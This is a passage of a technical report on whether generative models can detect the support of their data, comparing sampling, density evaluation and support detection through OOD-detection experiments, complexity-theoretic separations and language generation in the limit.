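# Does a strong generative model know the support of its data? Generation, support detection and density estimation compared

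## Sampling, density and support: what each task asks

A generative model is a computer program that learns from examples to make new examples of the same kind, such as photographs or text. We usually treat the training set as a sample from an unknown probability distribution, which describes how likely some process in the world is to produce each possible example. Some images, for instance, are far more likely than others. The model learns to approximate that distribution.

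"Approximating" a distribution can mean several things. A learner may be asked to draw new samples from it, to give the probability of a particular item, or only to decide whether an item could have come from it at all. A learner that does one of these well can still do another badly. For example, a model that generates convincing pictures of dogs has presumably learned what dogs look like, but it may still fail to flag a picture of something else. Trained image models have ranked images from other sources above their own training data, and there are several separate reasons why a model can generate well but recognise poorly.

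The names for the sampling and probability tasks come from Kearns and colleagues, and *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) restates their definitions. A *generator* turns strings of random bits into items whose distribution approximates the true one. An *evaluator* takes an item and returns a probability if the data are discrete (a text, an image stored as integers) or a probability density if they are continuous. Kearns and colleagues measure the error of both with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the model's. A perfect model has a KL divergence of zero.

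The remaining task is support detection. The *support* of a distribution is the smallest closed set that contains all its probability. For discrete data, this is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. A fair die and a die loaded to land on six 90% of the time have the same support, the numbers one to six. A support detector only decides whether an item is in the support, so it should give the same answers for both dice even though their probabilities differ.

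Given unlimited computing time, a generator for discrete data can do all three jobs. To find the probability of an item $x$, run the generator $g$ on every possible string $b$ of $r$ random bits and count how often $x$ comes out:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{|\{b \in \{0,1\}^r : g(b) = x\}|}{2^r}$$

The item is in the generator's support exactly when the count is at least one. If the generator uses a few thousand random bits, counting by brute force is infeasible, and for some distributions, under standard computational assumptions, no efficient alternative exists (the next section gives the formal separation).

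### What each kind of model provides

Tewari surveys five families of generative model, and they differ in which of the tasks they perform.

*Autoregressive models*, which include nearly all large language models, represent an item as a sequence and predict each element from the ones before it. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the predicted probabilities, so the evaluator is exact. The generator samples one element at a time from the same predictions, but users often trim them first with methods such as top-$k$ sampling, which keeps only the $k$ most probable elements at each step. The trimmed generator can't produce some sequences to which the untrimmed evaluator still gives a positive probability, so the two can have different supports even though they use the same trained network.

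*Normalizing flows* draw a random vector $z$ from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and push it through an invertible function $f$. Since $f$ has an inverse, one can trace any input $x$ back to the $z$ it came from and correct for the stretching of space on the way:

$$p(x) = p_z(f^{-1}(x)) \cdot |\det Df^{-1}(x)|$$

This is exact too. The price is that every layer of the network must be invertible, which limits what it can express.

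*Variational autoencoders* (VAEs) draw a latent vector, usually much shorter than the data, and a decoder network maps it to an output with a little Gaussian noise. The density of $x$ is an integral over all latent vectors that might have produced it, which cannot be computed in practice. A second network, the encoder, therefore approximates the distribution of latent vectors given $x$, and this approximation gives a lower bound on the log-density. The bound falls short by exactly the KL divergence between the approximation and the true distribution. This gap varies between inputs, so the bound can rank two inputs differently from the model's actual density.

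*Generative adversarial networks* (GANs) train a generator network against a discriminator, a classifier that tries to tell real examples from generated ones. They have no density evaluator. If the latent vector is shorter than the image, the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface in the space of images and have no density in the ordinary sense. *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models* (2016) substitutes a different probabilistic model that has a likelihood, and estimates that likelihood by annealed importance sampling, which approximates a hard integral through a chain of easier ones. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) objects that this requires extra assumptions and has given poor estimates in some cases.

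A cruder way to estimate a density from a sampler is the Parzen window, which draws perhaps 10,000 samples, centers a small Gaussian on each, and averages the Gaussians. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Samples from the true distribution scored 243 nats (a nat is a unit of log-likelihood in natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits), while samples from a simple model built with k-means clustering scored 313. Because the method ranked the k-means model above the true distribution, it is no use for evaluating generative models.

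A GAN's discriminator learns to separate real samples from generated ones, but this does not make it a support detector. According to Tewari, the best possible discriminator returns $p_{\text{real}}/(p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{model}})$, which equals one half on all the data once the generator is perfect. On an input that neither source ever produces, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so training does not constrain the output there.

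*Diffusion models*, the most recent of the five, learn to undo noise. Training adds Gaussian noise to an example in many small steps, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, often over hundreds of steps. Like the VAE's, the training objective derives from a lower bound on the log-likelihood, but the usual version drops the weights that would make it the bound itself. The network in effect learns the *score*, the gradient of the log-density with respect to the input. Tewari describes recovering the density from the score as typically intractable.

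| Family | Draw a sample | Density of a given input | Membership of the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Yes, element by element | Exact | Not offered |
| Normalizing flow | Yes | Exact | Not offered |
| Variational autoencoder | Yes | Lower bound | Not offered |
| Generative adversarial network | Yes | None | Not offered; one can search for a latent vector that reproduces the input |
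| Diffusion model | Yes, over many steps | Lower bound, and an estimate of the score | Not offered |

The entries in the last column are discouraging because of how these models are built. An autoregressive network normally gives every possible next element some positive probability. A flow that starts from a Gaussian and maps onto the whole space has positive density everywhere, and so does any model that adds Gaussian noise as its last step. So the support of most trained models, taken literally, includes every possible output, and checking whether a particular output is in it isn't useful.

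The training objective also affects which kind of error a model makes. Theis and colleagues fitted a single isotropic Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Maximising likelihood gave a wide Gaussian that covered all the data and a lot of empty space. Minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which GAN training approximates, gave a narrow one that covered only part of the data. So we should expect likelihood-trained models to include regions outside the support, and GANs to miss parts of it.

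### Novelty as low density

The idea of using a density to spot foreign inputs predates these methods. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) addressed the difficulty of showing that a trained neural network would remain reliable in routine industrial use. He identified input that differed significantly from the training data as one important source of error, proposed a quantitative measure of novelty, and tried it on a system for monitoring oil flow in pipelines.

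*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) states the rule inherited from him in modern terms. One estimates the density $p$ of the training inputs, chooses a threshold $\lambda$, and treats an input $x$ as familiar if $p(x) > \lambda$. The set of points above the threshold is a *density level set*. One usually chooses $\lambda$ so that this set holds a fixed share of the probability. If that share is 95%, for example, one genuine input in twenty will raise a false alarm. An input from the training source is *in-distribution*, and an input from any other source is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

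Interest in such a detector has grown since. Most classifiers rest on the assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data, and Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that classifiers can give misleadingly confident answers on inputs unlike any they were trained on. For example, a network that sorts pictures into ten animals will label a picture of a lorry as one of those animals. In medicine or in a self-driving car, it is better for the system to flag the unusual input so that a person can check the result or gather more information. In other applications, the goal is to find the unusual cases themselves. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) lists fraud, disease outbreaks and fatal machine errors among the things a novelty may turn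 out to be.

Researchers have studied this problem under several names. Novelty detection usually assumes a clean sample of normal data that share one theme. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal items hidden in the training set. Open-set recognition asks a classifier to name the known classes and also reject unknown ones. But Salehi and colleagues note that people use these names interchangeably. This report uses "OOD detection" throughout.

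Requiring the familiar region to hold 95% of the probability doesn't explain why it should be the region where the density is high, since infinitely many regions hold 95%. For a standard Gaussian on a line, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 does, but so does everything below 1.64, and so does the whole line except the interval from −0.06 to 0.06, where the density is highest. The first of these is the level set, the smallest region that holds 95%. Its small size is a reason to choose it only if we have no idea where novelties fall.

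Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, made that condition exact. Let $h_0$ be the density of familiar inputs and $h_1$ the density of novelties. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector that catches the most novelties at a fixed rate of false alarms thresholds the ratio $h_1(x)/h_0(x)$. If $h_1$ is constant, this is the same as thresholding $h_0$ alone, so Bishop's rule is optimal. If the novelties instead gather where $h_0$ is high, Bishop's rule can do arbitrarily badly. They propose collecting a second, unlabelled sample that may contain novelties and training a classifier to separate it from the clean one.

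### Two numbers for reading the results

Raw likelihoods are hard to compare between images of different sizes because they depend on the number of values in the image. *Bits per dimension* corrects for this by dividing the negative log-likelihood, in base 2, by the number of input values. A lower score means that the model assigns the input a higher probability. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so a model that assigns every image the same probability scores 8 bits per dimension. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), in *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, trained PixelCNN, an autoregressive image model, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. It averaged 3.12 bits per dimension on new photographs from the same set, or about 9,585 bits per image, compared with 24,576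 for the raw file. A lossless compressor that uses the model's probabilities can produce a file almost exactly as long as the negative log-likelihood.

A continuous model trained on integer pixel values can reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating its density on the integers, without learning anything about images. The accepted fix is to add uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to every value. Theis and colleagues show that the average log-density on the noisy data then never exceeds the log-likelihood of a discrete model that gives each image the total density over the unit cube of its possible noisy versions. This makes likelihoods from continuous and discrete models comparable.

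The usual metric for detectors is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more foreign than a random in-distribution one. Suppose a detector ranks images by negative log-likelihood, with higher values counting as more foreign. Three in-distribution images have values of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.5 bits per dimension, and two OOD images have 3.3 and 4.0. The image at 4.0 ranks above all three in-distribution images and the image at 3.3 ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank OOD inputs as less foreign than in-distribution ones, which happens with image models on some pairs of datasets. The AUROC needs no threshold, but it depends on which two datasets are compared, so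 a detector with 0.99 against one kind of OOD image may have 0.4 against another.

### Two mixtures that pull the tasks apart

Two artificial models show how far the tasks can diverge even when nothing has gone wrong in training. Both mix the true distribution of small colour photographs with uniform noise, where each of an image's 3,072 values is random, so it looks like television static.

A model that draws from the true distribution 99% of the time and from noise 1% of the time is a nearly perfect generator, since only about one sample in a hundred is static. It is also a nearly perfect evaluator, because it gives any real photograph at least 0.99 times its true probability. Its KL divergence from the truth is therefore at most $-\ln 0.99$, about 0.01 nats for an entire image. But the noise can produce any image, so the model's support is every possible image. A detector that accepted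 everything in that support would never reject anything. Cutting the noise to one sample in a billion would improve the samples and densities further but leave the support unchanged.

This is why practical detectors use a density level set instead of the support. PixelCNN's 9,585 bits can stand in for the code length of a typical photograph under the true distribution, and its code length under the mixture is practically the same. A sheet of static takes 24,576 bits under the noise distribution, plus 6.6 bits because the mixture draws from the noise only one time in a hundred. Any threshold between these two code lengths keeps the photographs and rejects the static.

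The other model reverses the proportions: 1% true distribution, 99% noise. Theis and colleagues present this case, which they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Write $p$ for the good component and $q$ for the noise. Since the noise term can only add to the total,

$$\log[0.01\,p(x) + 0.99\,q(x)] \ge \log[0.01\,p(x)] = \log p(x) - \log 100$$

The loss is at most $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats or 6.6 bits, for the whole image. Spread over 3,072 values, that is roughly 0.002 bits per dimension, which would raise PixelCNN's 3.12 to 3.122, a difference too small to show in a table of results. When Zhang and colleagues restricted the same kind of model to a small neighbourhood around each pixel, the figure rose from 3.12 to 3.25, or about 400 bits per image. Theis and colleagues report that differences between models on CIFAR-10 can be as large as thousands of nats.

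The model is hopeless as a generator, with 99 samples out of 100 being static. It can still tell photographs from static, and very well. The probability that an input $x$ came from the good component is

$$\sigma(\ln p(x) - \ln q(x) - \ln 99)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a typical photograph $\ln p(x)$ exceeds $\ln q(x)$ by more than 10,000, next to which $\ln 99$ is nothing, and the result is 1 to thousands of decimal places. Theis and colleagues use the formula to argue that such a model would also classify images or fill in missing pixels almost as well as $p$ alone.

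If we apply Bishop's rule here with a threshold chosen so that the level set holds 95% of the *model's* probability, the set must include most of the static, because most of that probability is there. The threshold must instead come from real photographs held out from training, and then the detector works as before. The same precaution is sensible with any trained model, since its samples may not be as good as the data.

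Theis and colleagues describe the opposite failure. A lookup table that stores enough training images and reproduces them with noise too faint to see generates flawless pictures, but it assigns terrible likelihoods to photographs it has not stored and would reject them if used as a detector. Comparing samples with their nearest neighbours in the training set is a weak test for this copying, because shifting a CIFAR-10 image by two pixels was enough to change its nearest training image. Mixing the table with a good density model, 99 parts to one, gives excellent samples and a log-likelihood at most the same 4.6 nats below that of the density model alone.

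These examples are artificial, and no one trains a model to produce static. How closely the abilities are related in models people do train is an empirical question. Theis and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models with better likelihood also produced image patches that fooled human observers more often, though the patches were small and all the models had been fitted by maximum likelihood. In current diffusion models, the relation seems to be slightly reversed. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that models with better likelihood often had a slightly worse Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the statistics of generated images, as computed by a standard image-recognition network, are from those of real images.

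## How computational limits separate generating from recognising

The two mixtures at the end of the last section separate the tasks by where they place probability. Limits on computing time can also separate them. For some distributions, a computer can draw a sample in a fraction of a second but would need longer than the age of the universe to compute that sample's probability, even when the programmer knows the distribution exactly.

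*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) introduced the framework for studying such cases. A learning algorithm draws samples from an unknown distribution over strings of $n$ bits, knowing only that the distribution belongs to some class, such as all distributions that come from circuits of one simple type. Given an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$, it has to output a circuit in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of those numbers. (Computer scientists treat "polynomial" as the formal version of "feasible", and "efficient" has that meaning below.) The class is learnable *with a generator* if, except with probability $\delta$, the circuit is a generator within KL divergence $\epsilon$ of the true distribution, and learnable *with an evaluator* if the circuit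 is an evaluator that meets the same bound. A model that gives every string the same probability has a divergence of at most $n$ bits, so a divergence of $n$ counts as random guessing in this framework.

### A circuit of OR gates

Their main example is a circuit in which each output is the OR of a few random input bits. (An OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.) Flip three fair coins $a$, $b$ and $c$, and output ($a$ or $b$, $b$ or $c$, $a$ or $c$). Drawing a sample takes three coin flips and three gates. The eight equally likely inputs give the following:

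| Inputs $abc$ | Output | Probability of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 1/8 |
| 100 | 101 | 1/8 |
| 010 | 110 | 1/8 |
| 001 | 011 | 1/8 |
| 110, 101, 011, 111 | 111 | 4/8 |
| none | 100, 010, 001 | 0 |

We can decide whether a string is possible without the table. An output of 0 forces every input of its gate to 0. We apply all the zeros, then check that each gate with output 1 still has at least one free input. If so, setting all the free inputs to 1 produces the string. For 100, the second output forces $b$ and $c$ to 0 and the third forces $a$ to 0. This leaves the first gate with no free input, so the string is impossible. For 111, there are no zeros to apply, so the string is possible. The check takes a single pass over the wires, however many gates the circuit has.

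Finding the probability of 111 is much harder in general. It is the number of inputs that satisfy all of ($a$ or $b$), ($b$ or $c$) and ($a$ or $c$), divided by 8. We can list the inputs for three coins, but $n$ coins have $2^n$ inputs. Counting the solutions of such formulas is *#P-complete*, which means that an efficient method would also count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Support detection is easy here because it only requires knowing whether a solution exists, and setting every variable to 1 always gives one.

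Kearns and colleagues turned this into a theorem with a single circuit that handles every formula of a given size. For each possible clause ($x_i$ or $x_j$), the circuit has an extra coin $z_{ij}$, a control output that copies $z_{ij}$, and a clause output equal to ($z_{ij}$ or $x_i$ or $x_j$). In a string whose clause outputs are all 1, a control output of 0 includes the clause in the formula, while a control output of 1 leaves it out because $z_{ij}$ already makes the clause output 1. With $\ell$ possible clauses, the probability of the string is exactly $2^{-\ell}$ times the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula. So no evaluator of polynomial size exists for these circuits unless every counting problem in #P has circuits of polynomial size, which most complexity theorists doubt.

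A learner can still recover the whole circuit from samples. In the three-coin example, each output is 0 one time in four, or $2^{-2}$, so each gate has two inputs. Any two outputs are both 0 one time in eight, or $2^{-3}$, so their gates use three coins in total and share one. All three outputs are also 0 together one time in eight, so the three gates use only three coins, and no coin feeds all of them. Only one wiring fits, up to the names of the coins. The general algorithm adds one gate at a time by similar reasoning. If the number of inputs per gate has a fixed limit, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and, with high probability, reaches a KL divergence of exactly zero.

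The learner then has a perfect generator and a perfect support detector, but no evaluator. Because the hardness theorem concerns exact probabilities and a learner is allowed a small error, Kearns and colleagues conclude only that learning with an evaluator is unlikely to be possible.

Other assumptions give cleaner cases. In one, every bit of the string except the last is a coin flip. The last bit is the parity of a hidden subset of the others (1 if the subset contains an odd number of ones), but it is flipped with some fixed probability between zero and one half. Every string can occur, so detecting the support is trivial. A good evaluator would reveal which last bit is more probable, and so solve the problem of learning a parity from noisy examples, which is assumed to be infeasible. Yet a small finite-state machine can generate these strings one bit at a time.

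Their *Hidden Coin* class is learnable with a generator but not with an evaluator. Let $N$ be the product of two large secret primes. With probability $r$ the source outputs a random square modulo $N$ (the remainder of $x^2$ after division by $N$). Otherwise it outputs a non-square, formed by multiplying a fixed non-square by a random square. The learner stores its samples. To generate, it picks one at random and multiplies it by a fresh random square, which gives a new number of the same kind. This almost reproduces the proportion of squares, although the learner cannot tell which of its numbers are squares. An evaluator would have to distinguish squares from non-squares, which no efficient algorithm can do without the primes under the *Quadratic Residue Assumption*. If $r = 1$, only squares occur, so deciding whether a number belongs to the support is the same infeasible problem.

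### A generator whose support nobody can test

Someone who holds the two primes can test the support of a Hidden Coin distribution, but even someone who knows the full program of a *pseudorandom generator* can't efficiently test its support. A pseudorandom generator is a fast deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. More exactly, any efficient test accepts the two kinds of string at rates that differ by less than any inverse power of the seed length.

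Suppose the program stretches $n$ bits to $2n$. There are $2^n$ seeds, so it can output at most $2^n$ of the $2^{2n}$ possible strings, a fraction of at most $2^{-n}$. For $n = 128$ that is about 3 in $10^{39}$. An efficient support detector would accept every output of the program, but it would accept a random string with probability at most $2^{-n}$. It would therefore tell the two apart almost perfectly, which by definition no efficient test can do. The definition keeps only the seed secret, so this holds even if the person who writes the test can read the program's code. Anyone can therefore sample from the distribution perfectly without being able to detect its support efficiently. An efficient exact evaluator is also impossible, since a string is in the support exactly when its probability is above zero.

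Tolerating some false alarms doesn't help either. An efficient detector that accepts 95% of the program's outputs must also accept about 95% of random strings. The same holds at every threshold, so its AUROC against random strings is practically 0.5. But this argument covers only foreign inputs that are themselves random. A detector can safely reject a string of 256 zeros, because a truly random string is almost never all zeros, and so the program's outputs almost never are either.

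Computational limits also make it hard to judge a generator by its samples. Kearns and colleagues considered strings whose first half is random and whose second half is a *pseudorandom function* of the first, meaning a function whose values look random to anyone without its secret key. They proved that, if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert), no efficient algorithm can learn either a generator or an evaluator for this class from samples. With the key, both are easy. A model that outputs random strings would produce almost no samples in the support. Yet Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, point out that no efficient discriminator could tell its samples from those of the true distribution.

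### Easy to verify, infeasible to produce

Conversely, *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* (Naor, 1996) constructs a class of distributions that is learnable with an evaluator but not with a generator. Tewari explains that anyone can compute the probability of an outcome from public information, but producing new valid outcomes requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is infeasible without a secret key.

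Digitally signed messages can be easy to recognise but hard to generate without the private key. The owner of a signature scheme signs with that key and publishes another that anyone can use to check signatures. Under the standard security requirement, an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on many messages of their choice must still be unable to sign a new one. Suppose the data are random 256-bit messages, each paired with its signature. Checking the signature then determines whether a pair is in the support. If every message also has the same number $s$ of valid signatures and the owner picks one uniformly, each valid pair has probability $2^{-256}/s$ and everything else has probability zero, so the check also gives an exact evaluator. A model trained on a million such pairs can repeat them, but if it regularly produced valid signatures on new messages, it would violate the security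 requirement.

Risteski and Vuong carried this idea into a standard model from statistical physics. An *Ising model* assigns each vector $x$ of $N$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$, a probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\langle x, Jx\rangle + \langle h, x\rangle\right)$$

where the matrix $J$ contains the interactions between the values and the vector $h$ pushes each value towards $+1$ or $-1$. Anyone who knows $J$ and $h$ can compute how much more probable one vector is than another. They encoded the checking algorithm of a signature scheme in these parameters, so that drawing a typical new vector amounts to forging a signature. An efficient learner fails even if it receives both the exact parameters and polynomially many samples. Nearly everything it outputs either matches a training example after a simple transformation or lies in a set to which the true distribution gives negligible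 probability. In their terms it memorises or hallucinates.

Efficient algorithms can learn to sample if the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $J$ differ by less than 1. For any constant above 1, however close, some models with an eigenvalue gap between 1 and that constant have this hardness. Those models are specially built, so the theorem doesn't imply that an ordinary Ising model with a gap just above 1 is hard.

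### What unlimited computation changes

All of these gaps close if computing time is free. The brute-force count from the previous section turns any generator into an evaluator and a support detector. To get a generator from an evaluator, list every string with its probability, lay the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, and output the string on whose stretch a random number falls. For a generator with 128 random bits, a machine that made a billion billion runs per second would need about eleven trillion years to finish the count. (Some separations survive even unlimited computation, when a learner sees only valid examples and has to work out the set they come from; the next section covers them.)

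Free computation still leaves the question of data. Perhaps a good sampler needs fewer training examples than a good density estimate. Singh, Uppal and colleagues (2018), in *Nonparametric Density Estimation with Adversarial Losses*, proved that under certain conditions it doesn't. They compare *minimax risks*: the expected error of the best possible method, from $n$ examples, on whichever distribution in the class is worst for it. Write $M_D$ for the risk of density estimation and $M_I$ for the risk of sampling. Then

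$$M_D(n) \le C \cdot M_I(n)$$

for a constant $C$ that depends on how we measure error. To see why, take a good sampler, draw a huge number of fake examples from it, and fit a density estimate to the fakes. As the number of fakes grows, the estimate approaches the sampler's own distribution, so it ends up about as close to the truth as the sampler was.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The error measure must obey the triangle inequality up to the factor $C$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence does, with $C = 2$, but the KL divergence that Kearns and colleagues use does not for any $C$.
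- Density estimation within the class must become arbitrarily accurate with enough data.
- We must be able to draw as many fakes as we like.
- The sampler's own distribution must belong to the class. If the class contains only smooth densities, for example, the sampler's density must be smooth too. Singh and colleagues call this the most mysterious condition, because theorists know little about the best samplers for large classes.

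They conclude that samplers should suffer from the same curse of dimensionality as density estimators. For densities on $d$ dimensions with $t$ derivatives, the error typically falls like $n^{-t/(2t+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For small colour photographs $d$ is 3,072, so with $t = 1$, halving the error takes $2^{3074}$ times as many examples. Real image models are trained on far fewer, so photographs must have much more structure than smoothness alone.

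The theorem also has little to do with support, because it concerns error over the whole distribution. The previous section's model, which mixes 1% static into the true distribution, is within 0.01 of the truth in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same set). But its support is the set of all possible images.

### The assumptions behind the separations

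Every proof of these computational separations relies on an unproved assumption. No function now used in cryptography has been proved to be one-way, and we don't know whether one-way functions exist at all (Quanta Magazine). Pseudorandom generators can be built from one-way functions, and much of the gap between generating and evaluating closes if no such functions exist. *Hardness on Any Samplable Distribution Suffices* (Ilango, Ren and Santhanam, 2021) links one-way functions to the difficulty of analysing samples from efficient generators. *A Meta-Complexity Characterization of Quantum Cryptography* (Cavalar, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) states that one-way functions exist exactly when some efficient generator has outputs whose probabilities are hard to estimate on average.

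A generator with $r$ random bits is a function from those bits to its output. If there are no one-way functions, an efficient inverter can take a typical output $x$ and find random bits that produce it. To estimate the probability of $x$, we can add random yes-or-no constraints on the bits until the inverter finds nothing. Each constraint rules out about half of the remaining bit strings that produce $x$, so if the inverter fails after about $k$ constraints, about $2^k$ bit strings produce $x$, and its probability is about $2^{k-r}$. The inverter also gives a support detector, which runs the generator on the bits the inverter finds for $x$ and accepts if the output is $x$. This detector never accepts a string outside the support, and it rejects only a small share of the generator's samples.

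In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula with three variables per clause has a solution. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number $n$ of variables. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is how the OR-gate probabilities are computed, so for circuits with three inputs per gate one can now compute them in subexponential time.

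The separations survive this result because they only require that no *polynomial* algorithm exists. A running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is subexponential, but with 10,000 variables it is a 31-digit number. Pseudorandom generators are safer still from this result. A 3-SAT formula that asks whether some seed produces a given string needs roughly one variable for each gate in the program's circuit, and there are usually far more gates than bits in the seed. The result also has no practical effect, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. Still, the hypothesis was false, and researchers had relied on it for many results.

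### What follows for natural data

If the assumptions hold, no general method turns every efficient generator into an efficient support detector, or every evaluator into a generator. So anyone who argues that a model must be able to recognise dogs because it draws them well needs a reason specific to dogs or to the model.

These results don't show that recognising dogs is hard, because Kearns and colleagues and Naor designed their distributions to contain a hard problem. Other classes in the same framework are easy for all three tasks. If we replace the OR gates with parity gates, each output bit is either a fixed sum of earlier bits or a fresh coin flip, and Kearns and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that determines which. A string that violates one of the sums has probability zero, and every other string has probability $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is now the number of coin flips. The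 same short description can therefore be used to generate strings, compute their probabilities and detect the support.

Real data may well include cases where generating and recognising differ in difficulty. Internet text includes signed messages, for instance, and a language model can learn what a signature looks like without being able to produce a valid one. Some physical sources are also easier to sample from than to evaluate. A quantum computer can sample efficiently from *IQP circuits*, a restricted type of quantum circuit, but their output probabilities are #P-hard to compute. *Machine learning applications for noisy intermediate-scale quantum computers* (2022) compares these circuits to the examples of Kearns and colleagues. Nobody has shown that photographs or ordinary prose have such a gap in difficulty.

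Xiao proved in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate* that if learning to classify from labelled examples is hard for inputs from efficient sources, then learning to generate is hard too. A learner that could imitate every efficient source would therefore also give a way to learn classifiers. Such a learner can't exist if one-way functions do, and the theorem doesn't imply that a model which has learned to imitate one source has a detector for it.

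PixelCNN and normalizing flows can quickly compute the exact density of any image, so computation is often not the obstacle for the image models discussed so far. When such a model assigns higher density to images from outside its training distribution than to its own training data, the cause must be either the density it has learned or the use of density as the test.

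## Learning from valid examples only: language generation and hallucination detection

Most generative models train only on valid examples, such as photographs people took or sentences people wrote, with no examples from outside the support. The learner has to infer where the support ends from points inside it, and if those points don't determine the answer, unlimited computing time doesn't help. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026) points out that OOD detection with a yes-or-no answer is a problem of this kind, and relates it to an older problem in the theory of language learning.

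In that theory, a *language* is any set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements about some subject. If the language consists of true statements, a plausible string outside it is a *hallucination*. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The theory mostly leaves probabilities out. When the strings come from a distribution, the language is its support.

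### Two games against an adversary

Gold defined the original game in 1967. A learner has a numbered list of candidate languages $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ and can check whether any given string belongs to any given candidate. An adversary secretly picks one candidate as the target $K$ and shows its members one at a time. The adversary may use any order and repeat strings, but every member of $K$ must appear at some finite step. The learner never sees a string marked as invalid, and nobody tells it whether its guesses are right.

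After each string, the learner names a candidate. It *identifies* $K$ in the limit if every guess is correct from some step on, though it need not know when it has reached that step. Gold proved that no learner can do this even for the collection of regular languages, the sets of strings that finite-state machines can recognise. In 1980 Angluin characterised exactly which collections allow it, and few of them are interesting.

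Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept the adversary but had the learner output a string of its own after each string it sees. The learner *generates* in the limit if, from some step on, every output is a member of $K$ that the adversary has not yet shown. All the candidate languages must be infinite, since the learner could otherwise run out of new strings. Under that condition alone, they proved that generation is possible for every countable collection, meaning every collection that can be put in a numbered list.

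A simple example shows the difference. Let the strings be the positive integers $\mathbb{N}$, and let the candidates for the target be $\mathbb{N}$ itself and, for every $i$, the set $\mathbb{N} \setminus \{i\}$.

To generate, the learner can always take the larger of the largest number seen and the number of steps so far, and print that number plus one. This output is new because it exceeds every number seen. If the hole is at 7, the output can equal 7 only during the first six steps, and every later output is valid, even though the learner never finds out whether there is a hole.

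This learner's deadline depends on the target, and no learner can have one deadline for all targets. Whatever number a learner outputs after a thousand examples, the target may be the language that lacks exactly that number. But each language lacks only one number, so a learner that keeps moving to larger numbers can be wrong only once. Charikar and Pabbaraju (2024) proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* that every countable collection has a learner whose deadline, like this one's, depends on the target but not on the order of the examples. Such a learner must determine whether several candidate languages have infinitely many strings in common. Membership checks can't always determine this, and the paper showed that they are not enough to build such a learner even for collections of two languages.

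### How one algorithm generates from every collection

Valid examples can show that a candidate is too small, but never that it is too large. Suppose a learner generates from the first candidate on the list that contains everything seen so far. This fails when the list starts with $\mathbb{N}$, because no example can rule $\mathbb{N}$ out. If the hole is at 7 and the learner always prints the smallest number it has not seen, it ends up printing 7 forever.

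Kleinberg and Mullainathan get around this with *critical* languages. A candidate is critical at some step if it contains everything seen so far and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also does so. Each critical language therefore lies inside all the earlier critical ones. If a candidate listed before the target lacks some member of $K$, the adversary must eventually show that member, which eliminates the candidate. Once all such candidates are eliminated, the target is critical and stays critical, and every critical language further down the list lies inside $K$. At step $t$, the learner looks at the first $t$ candidates and generates from the last critical one, so its outputs are eventually always valid even though it doesn't know which candidate is the target.

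On our list, the critical languages are $\mathbb{N}$ and "$\mathbb{N}$ without $m$", where $m$ is the smallest number not yet seen. The language with a hole at the next unseen number isn't critical because it does not lie inside "$\mathbb{N}$ without $m$". The learner therefore skips $m$ and prints the next unseen number. If the hole is at 7, the adversary eventually shows 1 to 6, and from then on the learner skips 7. If there is no hole, skipping a number does no harm.

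With other collections, the last critical language can keep shrinking. The learner's outputs stay valid but may come from an increasingly sparse part of $K$.

### Checking whether a generator stays inside the language

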